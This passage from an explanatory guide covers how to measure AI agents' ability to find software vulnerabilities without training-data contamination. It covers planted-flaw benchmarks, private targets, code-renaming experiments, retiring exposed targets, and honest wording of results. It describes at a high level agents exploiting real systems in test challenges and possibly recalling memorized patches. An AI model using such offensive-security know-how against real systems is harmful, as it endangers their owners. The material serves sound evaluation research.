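Experts can plant new flaws in real projects instead. The AI Cyber Challenge, a US competition for automated security systems, used 63 handwritten flaws. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that planting flaws by hand is too expensive to cover a wide range of projects. *CyberForge* (Sriram and Manocha, 2026) automates the work and has planted 1,034 flaws in 80 C and C++ projects. Its tool accepts a flaw only if the project's own tests still pass and a generated exploit works on the altered program but not on the original.

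Sriram and Manocha made these flaws to train agents. An evaluator who uses a similar tool should therefore find out whether the model was trained on the tool's output, because such a model may have learned what planted flaws look like. A model that has memorized the original project might also detect which lines have changed.

For a claim about one product, that product is the obvious target, even though outsiders can't repeat the test. Reproducibility matters more for a public ranking of models, so moved flaws or purpose-built software may be better. An evaluator who has the resources to test two targets could use a private one for the main result and a public one so that others can check the method.

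### Three designs and what each keeps from the model

A test's answer is least likely to be in a model's training data if nobody knows it yet. The AI security lab Irregular takes this approach in *FrontierCyber*, a benchmark of real phones, databases, hosted services and networks. Each challenge has an environment (the real system with its normal defences), an objective (the result the agent must achieve) and a configuration (the agent's starting access, tools, information and budget). For example, an agent might start inside a phone app with no special permissions and have to steal a file from the Downloads folder.

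Irregular hides a secret value that the agent can obtain only by achieving the objective, so scoring doesn't require a list of flaws. It doesn't plant flaws or suggest a route. It also places markers that reveal partial success. For example, a phone's browser shouldn't be able to learn which other apps are installed, so if the unusual name of a planted app appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably got past that restriction.

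One of Irregular's design principles for its cyber challenge set is "pristine challenges", meaning challenges that avoid training-set contamination. In FrontierCyber, this can apply only to the solutions, because the targets include FFmpeg, PostgreSQL and Redis, whose code has been public for years. Irregular therefore accepts that models may know the code, but tries to ensure that they don't know the flaw. It also includes older versions with published flaws, but labels them separately because they test exploitation of a known flaw rather than discovery.

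The main drawback of this design is that nobody knows in advance how hard a challenge is. Irregular predicts the difficulty from features such as the programming language, the strength of the defences and how closely people have already examined the system. Experts then compare the prediction with what the models achieved. A failure on a single challenge is hard to interpret because there may have been no practical way in, so Irregular judges models on the whole set. Irregular reports in its announcement that models found new vulnerabilities, but it gives no success rates.

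Once someone discloses a flaw, a challenge built on it may become what Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* calls "a known-bug exercise". Irregular therefore records a snapshot of the challenges, software versions and scoring rules, and compares models only if it tested them on the same snapshot at the same time. Their exposure can still differ. If a vendor disclosed a flaw in May, a model with a June training cutoff may know about it, but one with a March cutoff can't, even if both take the test on the same day. The report should give each model's training cutoff as well as the test date.

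SWE-Test uses public programs but keeps the answers private. Shi and colleagues run a fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs, until one of them makes the program take a branch that no earlier input had reached. They hide that input and give the agent the source code and the branch's location. The agent has to write an input that reaches the same branch. The hidden input proves that the task is possible.

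The 60 tasks come from 16 C and C++ programs. In one version, the agent can check how close its input came to the branch. Seven models, all running in Claude Code, solved an average of 36.4% of the tasks with this feedback and 19.3% without it. The best model, Qwen3.8-Max, solved 55.0% with it and 50.0% without it.

Because each task depends on particular lines in a particular build, its answer is unlikely to be in a model's training data. The training data may still cover the program well, and a project's public test files may contain an input that takes the same branch. The agents also had network access, so the design doesn't rule out runtime retrieval. However, the researchers can easily replace used tasks by running the fuzzer again.

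The result supports only a narrow claim, because getting a program to take a chosen branch helps in finding vulnerabilities but isn't the same as finding one. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this. They also ran a separate test in which agents explored programs for 12 hours each with no chosen branch, and five models found 13 distinct bugs in six programs.

*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested whether inexpensive models could rediscover 95 CVEs selected from those that the security company AISLE had found with its own AI system. The answers are public. The models received the vulnerable version of each project and were told which files to examine, but they did not receive the CVE's number, description or fix. The best model found 65 of the 95 over four attempts.

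A model may still remember a description that is left out of the prompt, and the researchers state that they can't exclude contamination. The results offer weak evidence that memory wasn't the main reason models succeeded. The typical model found 31% of the flaws in C code, which came from heavily discussed projects such as OpenSSL and curl, and 81% of those in JavaScript. If models had relied mainly on memory, one would expect them to do better on the famous projects. However, flaws in C code may be so much harder to find that the difficulty hides the effect of memory.

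The researchers' wording fits this evidence. They claim "rediscovery" rather than discovery, and they note that supplying the files spares the models much of the search. They measure how many known flaws a model finds but don't estimate how many of its other reports are wrong. All of them worked with AISLE, which supplied the flaws and the scanner's basic design, and they tell readers to treat the benchmark as a vendor's.

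### What renaming and restructuring change

An evaluator who has only a familiar target can alter it. Renaming removes the distinctive words that connect the code with memorized text. If the evaluator renamed the endpoint /credit-notes/apply in the invoicing application, a memorized release note would no longer identify it by name. But the libraries, the order of operations and the business rules would stay the same, so a model that had memorized a problem with credit notes could still search for the code that handles them.

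Restructuring goes further by reordering statements, splitting functions or adding code that does nothing. This makes the code less recognizable but also harder to read, so a model may score lower even if it hadn't memorized the original.

Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026), in *Capture the Flags*, altered 16 public Python challenges without changing how to solve them. They tested nine models in 13 configurations, with five runs each.

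| Change to the code | Runs that solved the challenge |
|---|---|
| None | 98.0% |
| New names | 97.3% |
| Added loops, conditions, functions and comments, all with no effect | 64.0% |
| New names and the added code | 55.7% |
| Processing with a tool that encrypts text and compresses the code | 28.4% |

Renaming made almost no difference, so the models didn't need the original names. This doesn't rule out memorization of harder challenges, because the researchers deliberately chose challenges that earlier models could solve reliably. Models gain little from remembering a challenge they can easily solve by analysis.

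The larger drops mostly reflect extra work. Across the whole experiment, 97.9% of failed runs ended because the model reached its 200,000-token limit, and only 1.1% because it had submitted three wrong flags. With all the added code, the models made about twice as many tool calls. Treating the fall from 98.0% to 64.0% as a measure of contamination would therefore mistake the effect of the token limit for the effect of memorization.

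The evaluator can separate the two effects by making the same changes to software that the model has never seen. If restructuring lowers the score by 15 points on that software and by 25 points on the familiar target, memory is a plausible explanation for the extra 10. The two targets should be about equally difficult, and the agent needs a generous budget on both.

Moving an old flaw into newer code also changes its surroundings. Shen and colleagues search for the newest version of the same project in which they can still undo the fix. They then rename variables, rearrange the code around the flaw and write a corrected reference fix, so that a memorized patch no longer fits. However, a model's training data may include the newer version with the fix in place, which could help the model detect what was removed. The training data may also include the original advisory.

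Shen and colleagues built their benchmark because they suspected that agents were recalling old patches. On SEC-bench, a benchmark of public flaws, 25% of the agents' patches on average closely resembled the developers' own. Without access to the whole project, the same models produced such patches only 11% of the time. The researchers suggest that seeing more of the code helps an agent recall the patch. But agents can also test their patches, and programmers who correctly add the same missing check will write similar code. Measuring the resemblance for flaws that developers fixed after the models' training ended would show how often patches look alike when the models can't have memorized them.

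The pass rates suggest that the models didn't depend much on memorized patches. The usual standard checks only that one known input no longer crashes the program. By that standard, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex passed 97.3% of the SEC-bench tasks and 97.2% of the PatchBench tasks, which use moved and altered flaws. The comparison is rough because the two sets contain different flaws. Its final PatchBench score was lower, at 59.2%, because the researchers also tested each patch with other crashing inputs and checked that the program still worked properly.

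### When a private target is used up

A private target stops being held out when someone publishes its flaws, when its code leaks, or when testers send it to a provider whose terms permit training on it. Each event affects only models trained on data collected afterwards, so the target is still valid for testing an older model if that model can't look up the exposed material during the test.

An event may also affect only part of the target. The contractor's public fork in 2024 exposed the invoice-import module, so the evaluator can exclude that module's flaws and keep the rest. A leak of the reviewers' full list would expose all 40 flaws.

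Publishing a run's logs can have the same effect, because the logs may contain the agent's correct findings. Simecek and colleagues released their models' responses with the scoring labels, which lets others check the work. They also suggest using these records for fine-tuning experiments, but a model trained on them could no longer be fairly tested on HoF-Bench.

A target can also become useless without contamination, once every strong model finds nearly all its flaws. In *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, Constantin (2026) reports David Slater's claim that agents from Armadin, the security company he co-founded, beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. Slater sells such agents and the article gives no supporting figures, but several older benchmarks no longer distinguish between the best models.

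The following rules would work for the invoicing application.

1. Record the date of every exposure and the flaws it affects. For any model that may have trained on later data, move those flaws to a separate "known" group.
2. Keep using the known group to test whether a model can exploit published flaws, but leave it out of claims about discovery.
3. Before the first run, set a minimum number of unexposed flaws, such as 20, and retire the target for discovery claims when fewer remain. The invoicing application has 22 flaws with no known public source, so three more disclosures would end its use.
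4. Retire the whole target if the full source code or the list of flaws leaks.
5. Prepare a replacement early and run several models on both targets. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether a later change in scores comes from the models or from the new target.
6. Never delay a security fix to preserve a test. The company can repair its live product and keep a frozen, isolated copy for evaluations.
7. Once the target is retired and customers have installed the fixes, publish as much of it as the owner allows. Outsiders can then check the answers, which matters because private answer lists can contain mistakes like those OpenZeppelin alleged in EVMbench.

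Hosted evaluations also gradually make a private target less useful, as more providers receive its code. The evaluator should therefore save the private target for important tests and develop the agent on public software.

### Wording the invoicing result

The new model found 25 of the 40 flaws. An evaluator might be tempted to summarize the result like this:

> The model finds 62.5% of vulnerabilities in software it has never seen.

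This claim is too strong in nearly every respect. The model has almost certainly seen the libraries, and it may have read descriptions of 12 of the flaws. The 40 flaws are only the ones reviewers confirmed, not every vulnerability in the application. Results from one application can't establish a rate for software in general.

A more careful evaluator might write:

> The model found 25 of 40 confirmed flaws in a closed-source application that was absent from its training data.

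The count is now accurate, but the evaluator can't support the last part. The import module was public for three weeks, and nobody outside the model's developer has searched the training data. "Closed-source" describes how the company distributes its software and doesn't establish what the model was trained on.

The evidence supports a longer statement:

> With access to the source code but not the web, the model found 25 of 40 confirmed flaws in one closed-source invoicing application. It found 10 of the 12 flaws that had been publicly described before its training cutoff, 4 of 6 others in code with a known public source, and 11 of the 22 for which we found no public source. One module was briefly public in 2024, and a log suggests that the model remembered a support thread about a billing flaw. We could not inspect the training data or reliably measure how much prior exposure raised the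 score.

A reader assessing the risk to the application would look at the 25 out of 40 in this statement, and a reader interested in unknown flaws would look at the 11 out of 22. For a one-sentence headline, "The model found 25 of 40 known flaws in one application, some of them publicly described" is accurate.

The full report should disclose the facts that could change how a reader interprets the score:

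- **Model and agent:** the exact model version, its training cutoff and who stated it, the agent software, the reasoning setting, the tools, the network access and the budget. Shi and colleagues found that a higher reasoning setting alone raised one model's score from 25.0% to 38.3%.
- **Target:** its size, its share of third-party code, the version tested, and any hints such as a list of files to examine.
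- **Flaws and scoring:** who confirmed the flaws, what counted as finding one, and what happened to reports that matched no known flaw.
- **Runs:** the number of runs, their average score and its spread, and their cost and duration, as Conde and colleagues recommend. The report should also make clear whether 25 is the result of one run or the total from several. In HoF-Bench, a single attempt found on average only 68% of the flaws that the same model found in four.
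- **Exposure:** what the evaluator searched and when, every known leak or public description, who has had access to the code, and the results of the familiarity tests, including refusals.
- **Results by group:** separate counts for described flaws, other flaws in code with a public source, and flaws with no known public source, with their uncertainty.
- **Interests:** who paid for the evaluation, who chose the target, and whether any of them sell the model or a competing product.
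- **Future use:** which providers received the code during the evaluation, and under what terms.

Some of these facts may be confidential, since a list of unrepaired flaws would help attackers. If so, the evaluator can publish the counts and dates and let an independent reviewer check the details. The evaluator should name the reviewer in the report and state what they were allowed to see.
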